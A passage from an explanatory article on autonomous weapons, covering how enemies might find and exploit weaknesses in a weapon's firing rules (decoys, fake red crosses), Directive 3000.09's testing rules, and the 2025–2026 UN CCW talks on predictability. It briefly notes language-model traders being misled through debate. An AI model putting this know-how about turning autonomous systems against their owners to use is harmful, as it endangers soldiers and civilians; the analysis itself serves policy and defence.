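Using several models of weapon in a fleet makes it less likely that one trick will work on all of them. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of finding a usable weakness in any one model. If the fleet has only one model, there is a 10% chance that the whole fleet is vulnerable. With four models whose weaknesses are independent, the chance that all are vulnerable falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 34%. Mixing models therefore makes it less likely that an enemy can turn the whole fleet against its owners, but more likely that it can cause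 a single disastrous shot. The weaknesses may not be independent, especially if the makers use the same training data. The benefit of variety also depends on how the models interact, since debate among the language-model traders led them to accept false news.

### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, already requires testing for deception. Under its January 2023 version, tests must show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

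The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may change this wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The 2023 text requires new tests after changes to a system, which is sensible but discourages an owner from changing the rule often enough to confuse an enemy. It also exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from the extra review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, though they must still pass the tests. These exempt systems are the most like the imaginary gun, with fixed rules and little time for anyone to intervene.

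International talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused on predictability for a different reason. A weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit may strike civilians and soldiers alike, which the laws of war forbid. A group of experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.

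In January 2026, some participants in the CCW talks complained that agreed wording on predictability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter, *CCW Report*. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argued in March that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability. The wording had returned by summer. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed a draft that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

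The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report's risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

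The United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at the review conference in November, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. For now, no treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to be predictable or sets out how to reconcile that with being unpredictable to an enemy.

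### Predictable to whom?

Commanders, lawyers and enemies all want to know in advance what a weapon will do. Making the weapon erratic would be a poor defence, because its owner would certainly lose control of it, while an enemy might still find a trigger that works most of the time.

Secrecy is a partial solution, since the owner can test a rule thoroughly without disclosing it. Armed forces already keep some settings of radars and other equipment, known as wartime reserve modes, unused until a war starts so that an enemy cannot study them in peacetime. An autonomous weapon could have several tested settings, with the crew choosing one each day. However, crews get less practice with settings they can't use openly, and allies and outside inspectors have to take more on trust.

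Changing the settings gives only partial protection. If the gun's speed threshold varied between 100 and 500 metres a second, an enemy could no longer find it with four flights and rely on the answer the next day. But a decoy flying at 600 metres a second would still set the gun off every day, so an enemy who can afford a convincing decoy doesn't need to know the exact threshold.

A more promising defence separates what a weapon must never do from what it chooses to do. A lawyer mainly needs firm limits, such as no firing outside a given area and no firing at people. Within those limits, the weapon could vary when it fires, which targets it takes first and how many sensors must agree, provided that its makers have tested every option. The ICRC wants one such limit, which would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude a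 bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. An enemy could still draw fire with a dummy tank, but would find it harder to trick the weapon into attacking a bus.

Firm limits are predictable too, and the law makes some of them public. For example, an enemy can exploit the ban on attacking ambulances by painting a red cross on a truck. Changing the weapon's rule to prevent this would also remove the protection that real ambulances depend on.
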